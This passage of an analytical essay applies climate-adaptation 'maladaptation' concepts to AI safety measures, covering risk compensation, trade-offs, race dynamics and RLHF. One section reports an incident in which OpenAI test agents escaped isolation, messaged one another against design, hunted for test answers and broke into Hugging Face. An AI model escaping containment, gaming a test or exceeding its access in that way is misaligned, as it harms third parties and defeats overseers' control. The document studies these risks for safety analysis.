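The AI questions do not match the climate work exactly. Barnett and O'Neill's "reduced incentive to adapt" becomes two questions, because people may relax their efforts when a protection works or when they only think it does. Rebounding vulnerability has no row of its own, since the protected group can be harmed in any of the six ways. Eroded sustainable development is mostly absent too. Its nearest equivalent, a measure that leaves society less able to deal with later dangers, belongs with lock-in.

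The question about power is the least closely tied to its source in climate research. Climate researchers mainly ask whether a project leaves weak groups worse off, whereas the fear about AI is that a safety measure could give someone far too much control. The irrigation schemes in Afar, where influential people gained farmland and herders lost pasture, show that one project can do both. But nobody in Afar could have used the irrigation to take over a state, so we can learn little from the climate cases about how serious the danger is in AI.

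### How the danger, risk-taking and false assurance differ

A safety measure can increase the danger itself, encourage people to take more risk, or make AI seem safer than it is. These are easy to confuse because all three may lead to the same accident. Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, and builds a monitor to stop the agent when it does something dangerous.

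The monitor increases the danger itself if building it creates something harmful. For example, engineers might train it on a large collection of working cyberattacks, which a criminal then steals. This harm would occur even if the monitor made nobody feel safer.

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a real protection has made each act safer. Suppose the monitor stops half of the agent's dangerous actions, and the company knows this. If the company then gives the agent three times as many tasks, 1.5 times as many dangerous actions get through as before the monitor was added (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). The company may knowingly accept this because it earns money from the extra tasks and other people bear much of the risk.

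False assurance is a belief that a system is safer than it is, produced by something like a test, an audit or a label. Suppose the company thinks the monitor stops 90 per cent of dangerous actions, when it stops half. It gives the agent five times as many tasks and expects half as many dangerous actions to get through as before the monitor was added (5 × 0.1 = 0.5). Instead, two and a half times as many get through (5 × 0.5 = 2.5).

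Two thought experiments help to separate these mechanisms. If everyone learned exactly how well the monitor works, false assurance would disappear, but a well-informed company could still decide to take more risk. If the company stayed as cautious as before, neither risk compensation nor false assurance would cause harm, but the criminal would still have the stolen attacks. Real cases may combine these mechanisms. The company in the last example might have given the agent some extra work even if it had known the true figure.

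The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Publishing the monitor's true error rate would help against false assurance but would do little about risk compensation, which requires someone to limit what the company does with the added safety. Neither remedy would protect the collection of attacks, which the company would have to guard better or not assemble.

### Comparison with lists from AI safety

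People who work on AI safety have listed ways their work could do harm, and these lists provide a check on questions drawn from climate adaptation. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) gives eight. It opens with a remark by Holden Karnofsky, a prominent funder and researcher in the field, who puts the odds that his work does more good than harm at "worse than 51/49" but continues to do it. Schmied does not think AI safety work has been harmful on balance so far.

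Several entries fit the six questions well. Schmied worries that misleading safety work may create a false sense of security. Safety work can also speed up AI progress, through its techniques or by attracting talent and money. Schmied notes that AI safety activity contributed to varying extents to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. This faster progress belongs under the question about the danger itself, as does the suggestion that attempts to control AI systems might make them hostile.

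Power appears on the list more than once. Centralising control of AI raises the risk of authoritarian rule, while spreading it more widely raises the risk of misuse. Schmied also suggests that people seizing power with AI might be worse than AI seizing it, and that many safety efforts make a seizure by people more likely relative to one by AI. In *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on how AI safety work could backfire, Karnofsky similarly calls AI "too multidimensional" and says that reducing the danger from AI systems can increase the danger from the wrong people. This is a good reason to keep power as a separate question, because a measure that gave a company perfect control over its models would reduce the risk of loss of control but could make a coup easier.

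Other entries fit the six questions badly. Activism may polarise people against the cause, which counts as crowding out if it makes better measures harder to pass. Regulation could also contribute to war between great powers. Answering the six questions would not reliably reveal that risk, so anyone assessing an international agreement should consider it separately. Schmied also includes the possibility that AI systems are moral patients, meaning that their welfare matters in its own right, and that controlling them may wrong them. The six questions leave this out because it concerns whose welfare counts rather than how a measure raises risk.

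Schmied's list has no separate entry for risk compensation or displacement. Paz (2025) does cover displacement in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, a working paper on AI regulation, arguing that rules often push harm into areas with less monitoring. Paz also warns that audits and certificates can create a false sense of control, and that some paths are hard to leave once a market or institution has settled into them. Risk compensation is therefore probably the most useful addition from the climate cases, and it is easy to overlook in AI because it begins with a measure that works.

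### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

AI developers, unlike floods, can deliberately look for gaps in the rules. Paz describes how companies might respond to a law that sorts AI systems by risk. They could split a high-risk system into parts or rebrand it to stay below a threshold, move some of its functions to another organisation or country, or pass the risk on to their customers. People also react to climate measures, for example by buying houses behind a levee, but they seldom intend to undermine the measure. The climate cases may therefore understate how much evasion to expect from AI companies. Paz argues from the general behaviour of complex systems and gives little evidence of how often companies do these things, so the paper is a reason to ask whether a measure will displace risk, but not to assume that it will. A more encouraging difference from floods is that governments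 can fine developers or negotiate with them.

The danger from AI is also more directly man-made than climate change. A single adaptation project has almost no effect on the climate. Even the emissions that Barnett and O'Neill expected from Melbourne's desalination plant would have been a tiny share of the world's total. In AI, the company that adopts a safety measure is often the one building the dangerous system, and one new technique can spread across the industry. Whether a measure increases the danger itself therefore deserves more weight in AI than in climate adaptation. A developer can also decide not to build the system, an option that coastal towns don't have with climate change.

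A town can take decades to grow behind a levee, whereas AI developers may release several models in a year. Researchers can therefore see sooner how people react to an AI safety measure, but by the time they publish, the measure may apply to systems that nobody uses any more. Reckien and colleagues advise repeating an assessment over time, because the effects of climate adaptation can emerge long after a project begins. Assessments of AI safety measures would have to be repeated within months.

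The most serious limitation is that researchers can't observe the worst outcome repeatedly, as they can with cyclones. After a catastrophe in which people lost control of AI, there might be no chance to learn from it. Assessors therefore have to rely on intermediate signs, such as whether companies release models sooner after adopting a measure, whether users check the output less, or whether developers move abroad. These signs can help detect that a mechanism is operating, but not measure how much it changes the chance of a catastrophe, so any precise estimate of that would be mostly a guess.

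### Can case-by-case screening miss the political causes?

Shah, Haverkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond unintentionality*, object to the way most researchers explain maladaptation. Schipper, for example, calls poor planning its primary cause. Shah and colleagues accept that poor planning explains some cases but doubt that it explains why maladaptation keeps occurring in so many countries and sectors. They argue that adaptation passes through unequal systems shaped by colonialism, racism and capitalism, so its harms tend to fall repeatedly on the same groups, a pattern they call cyclical maladaptation. On this view the harm is foreseeable, and describing it as unintended makes it look like an accident that better planning could prevent.

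One of Shah and colleagues' examples is coastal Louisiana, where levees protected farmland but kept sediment from reaching the delta's wetlands. From the 1930s, oil and gas works broke up the wetlands further. After Hurricane Katrina the state began producing master plans for the coast, and the 2023 plan contains 77 projects. Research they cite found that the modelling and the choice of projects favoured the oil and gas industry and other powerful interests, and that the planning shifted vulnerability onto some marginalised groups. A planner who screened the 77 projects one by one might improve many of them, but would be unlikely to ask why these projects were on the list and others were not.

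Shah and colleagues don't think equity criteria are enough either. They discuss a resilience plan for Greater Miami that explicitly took race into account but still aimed above all to preserve the local economy, which had helped produce the racial inequalities. They fear that small reforms, such as more public participation in a particular project, will take the place of larger political change.

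The objection also applies to AI. Suppose the companies building the most capable models, known as frontier developers, also propose most of the safety measures, and propose only those that let them keep building. Each measure might pass all six questions, while the measures that would have burdened the companies most were never screened. Screening could even make matters worse by creating false assurance, since a developer that publishes six satisfactory answers may persuade a regulator that nothing more needs doing.

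This objection has a reasonable reply, which Shah and colleagues partly concede. They do not think better planning is futile, and they say that the structures they describe do not determine every outcome. If outcomes vary, somebody has to examine individual measures to find out which ones will do harm. The wider system alone does not easily explain Bangladesh's success in reducing cyclone deaths, or the gap between social safety nets and sea walls in Reckien and colleagues' scores. If the political causes make harm foreseeable, a screen can include them. Officials also can't wait for society to change before deciding on the measures in front of them.

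But this reply doesn't address the complaint about which proposals get screened. A partial remedy is to have people with no stake in a measure answer the questions, and to let them compare it with options its sponsors didn't propose. They would need access to the developer's information and some power to delay a decision. Whether they get either is a political matter, and Shah and colleagues are right about that.

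## Setting the comparison and adding up the risks

Before answering the six questions, a screener (the person or body assessing the measure) has to set the terms of the comparison by writing down five things: the measure as people would actually implement it, the realistic alternatives (including doing nothing), which risks count, which people count, and the period covered. Two screeners who agree on the facts can still reach opposite verdicts if they choose differently on any of the five.

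### Five choices that can reverse a verdict

A measure can work very differently in practice from how it was proposed. American fuel-economy rules were meant to save petrol. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996) summarises the risk analyst John Graham's findings on how people responded. Efficient cars cost less to run, so people drove more. The rules made new cars more expensive, so people had a reason to keep their older, less efficient ones. Manufacturers also built smaller cars, in which people were more likely to be hurt or killed in a crash. Similarly, someone screening a law that requires inspections of AI models should base the assessment on the number of inspectors the government will probably pay for.

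The choice of alternative is just as important. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) gives the example of workers who get hurt cleaning up toxic waste sites. Only the risk above what they would have faced in another job counts against the clean-up.

With AI, people often disagree about what the alternative is. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI developer Anthropic, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) that if everyone who shares his worries left the AI companies, others would take the investment and much of the talent. He thinks progress would slow only slightly and the result would be worse overall. Building advanced models in order to make them safer looks useful compared with that outcome, but it looks like part of the danger compared with a world in which every company slows down. Karnofsky has a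 large financial stake in the answer because his wife co-founded Anthropic, but anyone who disagrees with him still has to say what the other companies would do.

The choice of which risks to count can also reverse a verdict. Putting less chlorine in drinking water lowers the risk of cancer, but a study that Esty describes concluded that the extra waterborne disease would probably overwhelm the benefit. A screener who counted only cancer would therefore approve a change that probably does more harm than good.

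Airbags show why it matters whose lives a screener counts. Wiener cites official American figures from 1997, according to which passenger airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. That is a net gain of 132 lives, but the airbags mostly saved adults, so a screener who counted only children would have called them a hazard.

The period over which a measure is judged matters because its good and bad effects arrive at different times. Melbourne's desalination plant looked like a waste of money in 2015, when the city had not yet ordered any water from it, but like a useful reserve in 2026. A rule that slows one country's AI developers could look good after two years and bad after ten, if less careful foreign companies had overtaken them by then.

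Writing the choices down first makes it harder for the screener to change them later to suit a preferred answer, but none of this shows which choices are right.

### Counting the measure among the risks

The list of risks has to include any that the measure itself creates. Climate assessors were slow to build this into their framework. *A framework for complex climate change risk assessment* (Simpson, Mach and colleagues, 2021) examined three IPCC special reports, which discussed the risks of responses separately from hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The paper proposes treating the response as a fourth determinant of risk.

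In one of their examples, small-scale fishers in the Caribbean respond to declining catches in open water by turning to shallow water and to techniques that damage coral. Reefs reduce wave energy by an average of 97 per cent, so the damage leaves people on the coast more exposed to hurricanes. An assessor who considered only the storms, the houses and the owners' poverty would miss how fishing added to the risk.

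Simpson and colleagues also point out that decision-makers may knowingly accept a higher risk elsewhere to solve their own problem, so a screener should look for deliberate trade-offs as well as accidents. But Simpson warns in UCT News' *ACDI presents framework for complex climate change risk assessment* that policymakers may fear a response as much as the danger it addresses, or more, and end up doing nothing when action is most urgent.

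### Four kinds of risk trade-off

Analysts of health and environmental policy have terms for these side effects. *The low‐carbon risk society*, a paper on energy and climate policy, explains them using the treatment of high blood pressure as an example. The target risk is the one the treatment aims to reduce, here a heart attack or stroke. The target population is the people who hope to benefit. A countervailing risk is the chance of harm from the treatment, such as a drug's side effects.

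In *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), Graham and Wiener sorted trade-offs by whether the countervailing risk is the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. The AI examples below are invented.

| Trade-off | Type of risk | People affected | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Same | Same | A hospital installs an AI agent to stop cyberattacks, and attackers hijack the agent to get in |
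| Substitution | Different | Same | A state puts all advanced AI under one agency to prevent loss of control, and the agency's head uses it to seize power |
| Transfer | Same | Different | Large banks learn to block AI-written fraud, so criminals turn to small charities |
| Transformation | Different | Different | A developer teaches its chatbot to refuse violent requests, and the workers who label the violent training examples suffer trauma |

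An offset is usually the easiest to notice because it appears in figures that the people responsible for the measure already collect, such as the hospital's count of break-ins. Harm to other people is easier to miss. Esty, summarising Graham and Wiener, explains that regulators tend to disregard a risk that is spread thinly over many people or falls outside their mandate. Paz similarly argues that when harm moves out of the area covered by AI regulation, the regulator sees a partial success.

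The type of trade-off a screener finds also depends on how they define the target population. If the banks' regulator were responsible for everyone at risk of fraud, the attacks on charities would count as an offset and show up in its own statistics.

### The sum and its break-even point

Once the screener has listed the harms, the basic calculation is short:

net change in expected harm = Σᵢ (Δpᵢ × sᵢ)

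For each harm i, Δpᵢ is the change in its probability compared with the alternative, and sᵢ is its severity. Σ Δpᵢsᵢ is the sum of their products over all the harms, and a negative total means the measure reduces expected harm. Some measures change severity instead of probability, as when a hospital keeps paper forms in case its computers fail. The screener then compares probability times severity with and without the measure.

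Wiener recommends much the same rule for regulation in general. Regulators should maximize the reduction in the target risk minus the increase in countervailing risks. They should take side effects into account, but not reject every measure that has them.

Suppose a measure cuts the probability of a catastrophic loss of control by a fifth but adds one percentage point to the probability that a small group seizes power, perhaps because it lets only one company build advanced AI. Suppose too that the two outcomes would be equally bad. If p is the probability of loss of control without the measure, the measure removes 0.2p of risk and adds 0.01. It therefore reduces expected harm only if p is above 5 per cent (0.01 ÷ 0.2 = 0.05).

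| Loss-of-control risk without the measure | Risk removed (percentage points) | Risk added (percentage points) | Net change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 1 | +0.98 |
| 5% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 | −9 |

Informed people disagree about p so widely that their estimates can reverse the result of this calculation. In an interview with Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours in November 2025, the host, Rob Wiblin, said that similarly informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1 to 50 per cent. The measure in the example creates 50 times as much risk as it removes if p is 0.1 per cent, but removes ten times as much as it creates if p is 50 per cent.

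Toner worried that loss of control and concentrated power might both be serious risks, and she doubted that either concentrating AI or spreading it as widely as possible was the solution. The formula doesn't settle this, but it shows that a screener needs to know how much a measure would change each risk. A high existing risk of a power seizure does not by itself count against a measure.

The result also depends on the other inputs. If a seizure of power would be half as bad as loss of control, the break-even point falls to 2.5 per cent. If it would be twice as bad, the break-even point rises to 10 per cent. If the measure adds 0.1 percentage points instead of 1, the break-even point is 0.5 per cent.

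Expert surveys give only limited help. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts on 24 risks, including misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Even if companies and governments adopted cost-effective mitigations, the experts put the probability of catastrophe above 5 per cent for every risk and above 10 per cent for five of them. Taken at face value, these estimates put the measure in the example past its break-even point. But a catastrophe from misalignment need not involve a complete loss of control, and a group estimate can hide disagreement as wide as the one Wiblin describes. A screener who simply added the risks in the formula would also count some of the harm twice, because 24 risks of more than 5 per cent each add up to more than 120 per cent, which means the catastrophes must overlap.

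### Are such sums too arbitrary to use?

*Quotes* expresses doubt that anyone can weigh backfire effects against benefits precisely enough to say whether a measure against existential risk from AI is good or bad in expectation "without making an arbitrary call". Even a measure with no known side effects may have undiscovered harms and benefits. The example above is vulnerable to this criticism. None of its inputs comes from an observed frequency, and choosing 4 per cent for p instead of 6 per cent would reverse the verdict, though a screener could not defend that choice.

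Karnofsky gives reasons to think the problem goes beyond imprecise numbers. Research on aligning AI with human intentions might draw people towards a technique that fails and away from one that would have worked. He also argues that almost anything that affects policy either centralises or decentralises control of AI. Since either could be the wrong direction, the chance of doing harm approaches 50 per cent.

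Part of this disagreement is about how far ahead to look. Wiblin suggests that over the next 20 to 50 years, work on alignment or security may have 60/40 odds of helping rather than hurting, if it has any effect. Karnofsky broadly accepts that a narrower scope makes such odds more reasonable. His deepest doubts concern effects on everyone who will ever live, and he says malaria nets would look almost as uncertain by that standard. A screener can reasonably look only a few decades ahead, but the disagreement about loss of control would remain, because many people fear it could happen within that time.

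Wiblin also doubts that doubling all the effort on AI safety would have only a 51 per cent chance of helping. Karnofsky agrees that it would probably do better, because errors partly cancel out over many projects. If each of 1,000 equally important projects had an independent 51 per cent chance of helping and otherwise did harm, the helpful projects would outnumber the harmful ones about 73 per cent of the time. With 10,000 projects, this would rise to about 98 per cent. But real projects are not independent. If most of them rely on the same mistaken assumption, such as that fewer developers means less danger, adding more of them doesn't improve the odds. The argument that errors cancel out is also a better reason to fund the whole field than to adopt any particular measure.

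Esty argues that officials who do not weigh risks explicitly will still trade one for another, possibly under the influence of public fear and lobbying. Environmentalists in the 1990s had reason to distrust risk analysis, because some politicians were using it to obstruct regulation. One Republican proposal required an analysis covering 23 criteria for every rule that affected more than 100 people or cost more than $1 million. Critics also objected that industry could afford more experts than its opponents. Esty replied that an open analysis is harder to distort than a decision made without one. This argument is persuasive only if the screener publishes the inputs to its analysis, so that others can substitute their own.

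Esty distinguishes a "hard" use of risk analysis, in which the sum determines the decision, from a "soft" one, in which it only informs the decision. Only the soft use is defensible when the inputs are this uncertain. In the example, a government can't use the sum to settle whether to adopt the measure, but supporters and opponents can use it to see that they may be arguing about whether p is above 5 per cent.

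The argument about p matters less if a measure reduces one risk without raising another, because the total is then negative whatever p is. Wiblin's example is research on detecting hidden goals in AI models, which might expose both goals that arose by accident in training and a secret loyalty that somebody planted to seize power. Toner recommends more disclosure by AI companies, more technical expertise in government and better defences against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, calls options that reduce several risks at once "risk-superior moves". With airbags, the solution was to put children in the back seat and design airbags that adjust to the occupant.

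However, a screener can only establish that a measure has no known trade-off. Karnofsky worries that even alignment research could make developers more confident about pressing ahead. No one can trace every possible consequence. Wiener suggests investigating a further side effect only when the likely improvement in the decision is worth the cost and delay.

If the total is positive under some reasonable estimates and negative under others, the screener can ask for a redesign. To help even when p is 0.1 per cent, the measure in the example would have to add less than 0.02 percentage points to the risk of a power seizure. Nobody could measure a change that small, but designers could still try to reduce the added risk, for example by letting several companies build advanced AI under supervision.

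The screener could also wait for better evidence, though evidence about the worst outcomes might come too late. Wiblin suggests preparing policies both to centralise AI and to spread it, and choosing between them once it is clearer which danger is greater. Karnofsky objects that giving a government that option is not neutral, because nobody knows who will be in power when the time comes to use it.

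## Does the measure increase the danger itself?

An AI safety measure can add to the danger it is meant to reduce, much as air conditioning adds to the emissions that contribute to future heatwaves. This happens when something the measure produces, such as a technique, a company or a test, makes dangerous AI arrive sooner or behave worse.

### Safety research that makes AI more useful

Safety researchers have argued for years about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increased the danger from AI. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a version of it in 2017, partly to get AI systems to pursue goals that nobody could write down precisely. People compare pairs of a model's outputs and pick the better one. Another model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the original model to produce outputs that the predictor rates highly. In an early demonstration,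 a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

In 2022 OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3. People preferred answers from an RLHF-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original model with 175 billion. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year, and ChatGPT's success drew money and competitors into the field. Critics conclude that safety researchers gave the industry the technique that made its product sell.

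Part of the disagreement is over whether "capability" means what a system is able to do or how well people can get it to do what they want. RLHF gave people more control, which is what safety research is for. The 2022 comparison measured people's preferences, so it is weak evidence that RLHF gave models new abilities. But companies also earn more from models that do what customers want, and they spend the revenue on stronger models.

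Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's lead author, defended the work in 2023. He argued that simpler techniques, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well, so companies would soon have had useful chatbots anyway. In his view, people would have underestimated AI for longer without RLHF, and progress might then have come more abruptly. He also thought researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could tackle harder problems.

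The defence depends on how soon companies would have made the same progress without RLHF. Nobody can observe that, but the alternatives were simple and the commercial incentive was strong, so the delay would probably have been short. By the same reasoning, safety researchers deserve less credit for RLHF's benefits, since companies would have achieved those too.

### Companies founded on safety concerns

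Concern about safety also played a part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and each new company added a competitor in AI development. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, regarded AI as the greatest risk of the century. Elon Musk invested in DeepMind and said he wanted to keep an eye on the technology. In 2015 he co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others, partly because he feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind, was not careful enough. In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees who wanted more emphasis on safety left to found Anthropic.

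Each company has a defence. DeepMind argues that somebody was going to pursue human-level AI, and that people who took the dangers seriously were better placed to lead. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and its 2018 charter promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building such AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. Anthropic argues that important safety research requires access to the most capable models and that a leading company can set an example. There is some evidence that its example worked. Anthropic published a policy tying safeguards to its models' capabilities in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months, although outside researchers and the British government were also asking for them.

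Karnofsky argues that if worried people left AI companies, others would take the investment and talent. This argument is stronger for employees than for founders, because an employee who resigns is fairly easy to replace. Founders can bring together people and money that would otherwise have stayed dispersed, and their company may force older ones to move faster, as OpenAI did to Google by releasing ChatGPT. It is still unclear whether the three foundings did more good than harm, because that depends on how careful the leading companies would have been without them.

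### Information that intensifies a race

A law requiring AI companies to disclose how capable their unreleased models are could help governments prepare better, but the companies would also learn how close they are to one another. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) model the effect of that knowledge in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, two companies or states, each with its own level of capability, compete to build a powerful technology and decide how much to invest in safety. When one of them invests more, a disaster that would harm both becomes less likely, but its own chance of winning falls.

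Learning a rival's capability can increase or reduce the danger. If two rivals discover that they are close, each has a reason to take fewer safety precautions, because a little extra speed could decide the race. If they discover that they are far apart, extra speed matters less and they have more room for precautions.

The balance depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning, which Emery and colleagues call decisiveness. In a standard formula for such contests, a competitor with a lead of d wins with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−md)), where m is the decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a chance of winning of about 52 per cent if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10, and more than 99.9 per cent if m is 100.

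An earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that public information about capabilities could make a race more dangerous than private information, but it assumed that any lead guaranteed victory. Emery and colleagues show that the result holds only when decisiveness is high. When luck matters more, public knowledge is often safer, because only close competitors have much reason to cut corners, whereas under secrecy everyone has to allow for a close race. The paper's historical example is the American atomic bomb project, which favoured speed over safety partly because the government did not know how far Germany had got.

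Emery and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster, whereas in the older model only the winner's could. The race is riskier when both can, because competitors who are behind tend to cut more corners and each side can leave safety to the other.

No one has measured how decisive the AI race is, so we can't use the model to determine whether a particular disclosure law would help. But the model shows that transparency about capabilities doesn't necessarily improve safety.

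Experiments with people are only starting to test such ideas. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Races lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the player in front at the end won a prize. Unsafe choices increased the chance that a winner would lose all their earnings from the task. For a winner who had chosen unsafe development in every round, that chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

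Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players took about as many unsafe steps when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, the best predictor was what the rival had just done. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe.

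The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant only in the analysis that accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, those who were further behind were estimated to be less likely to play unsafe again.

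The experiment also can't show whether disclosure is dangerous, because every player could always see the rival's progress. But players could also see whether the rival had been careful, and a rival's safe choice made them more likely to switch to safe development. A law that made companies publish their precautions as well as their capabilities might therefore work better than one that revealed only their progress. That remains a guess until somebody runs the experiment with and without the information.

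### A safety test that led to an attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Developers need such tests to decide what safeguards a model requires. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models escaped their isolated environment, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for answers to the test. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

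The research institute METR found that about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. The disclosure came out before anyone had connected the attack to OpenAI, which later reported that agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset and used accounts on four other services.

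OpenAI traces the models' cheating and unauthorised messages to earlier training runs rather than to the test. But the test gave the agents tasks that may have been impossible and no good way to give up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the attack.

OpenAI had also left off protections that it uses for its public products. In its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) said it wanted to estimate the models' maximum ability, which it couldn't do if filters stopped them from attempting dangerous tasks. That is a good reason to remove the filters, but it doesn't apply to monitoring, because watching a model's reasoning doesn't have to lower its score. OpenAI did not run its monitors on this test, and later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted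 staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An internal team had also seen an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the significance of what the team had seen.

The test as OpenAI ran it was maladaptive compared with a realistic alternative, the same test with monitoring and stronger isolation. It is harder to say whether it was worse than no test, because without it OpenAI might have discovered the same behaviour later, in a more capable model. By late August the company had put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold and was requiring monitors on any training or test in which its stronger models use tools.

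Other developers may have had similar trouble. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by thezvi, quotes a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders says that Anthropic and Meta also reported models escaping their control. The letter gives no details, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

A different safety measure, the filters on commercial AI models, hampered the response to the attack. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. A victim without a suitable model and the computers to run it could have lost much more time. Hugging Face does not consider this an argument against such filters. A narrower remedy than removing them is to let verified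 defenders past them, and OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to its programme for doing so.

### Flaws that AI finds faster than people fix them

Defensive research can also produce dangerous knowledge, because attackers can use a description of a software flaw until somebody fixes the flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the company's strongest models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws and reports them to the maintainers, who are often volunteers.

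Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites figures from the security company VulnCheck. In early November, Anthropic's public ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported 4,866 more to maintainers. Anthropic's summary alongside the ledger (Anthropic, 2026) gives a higher figure, with 629 patched out of 5,087 reported, or about 12 per cent. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the higher figure includes every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. On either count, most of the reported flaws are still open.

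That doesn't show that Project Glasswing has helped attackers. The ledger hides the details of most flaws behind a coded fingerprint, so Anthropic can later prove what it found without revealing it now. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 published flaws to Anthropic and finds that attackers have exploited two. The second count covers only known attacks, and attackers might have found those two flaws without Anthropic. The flaws existed before Anthropic looked for them, and criminals with similar models could find many of the same ones. The largest added danger is probably theft of the list of unfixed flaws.

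The project also takes up maintainers' time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The company has therefore sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them. By early November, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports from Anthropic. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and six described minor ones. Maintainers who work through false alarms have less time for serious flaws.

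The ledger also leaves out much of the benefit, because it doesn't cover what Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. In an update on the project, Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Anthropic has an interest in reporting such results, but the patches do improve security if customers install them.

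Asking AI to write the missing patches could create new flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models repair six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom fixed a flaw completely without changing how the software behaved. Some patches passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. The sample was small and the flaws were complex. The failure rate may also be out of date already, because developers have since released stronger models. The study is still a good reason to have an expert check each patch.

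Project Glasswing has probably not made software less safe. Its fixes are real, and nobody has traced an attack to its findings. That judgment would change if the list of findings leaked.

### Writing about AI misbehaviour

Language models learn from huge collections of text, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers on how AI might deceive its makers. Models may learn from these that AI systems are expected to misbehave, in which case warnings about AI could help cause the behaviour they describe.

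Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four versions of a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary text, and another from ordinary text with most of the material about AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Each model then answered 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do, choosing between a good and a bad option. For example, the assistant could give its successor the goals its developers had specified or its own. The invented documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The researchers left out situations like those in the rest to see whether the effects spread.

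| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, held-back situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding documents about bad behaviour had a small effect, which did not spread to the held-back situations. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter took out 9 per cent of the main training data, including neutral discussion of AI. The result therefore can't show how much of the harm, if any, came from warnings by safety researchers.

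Developers train models further before release to make them helpful and safe. After such training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to these documents may make bad behaviour easier to train away, though they also report that some other ways of adding them caused a lasting increase in bad behaviour. The positive documents still helped after the further training. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on positive documents made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text.

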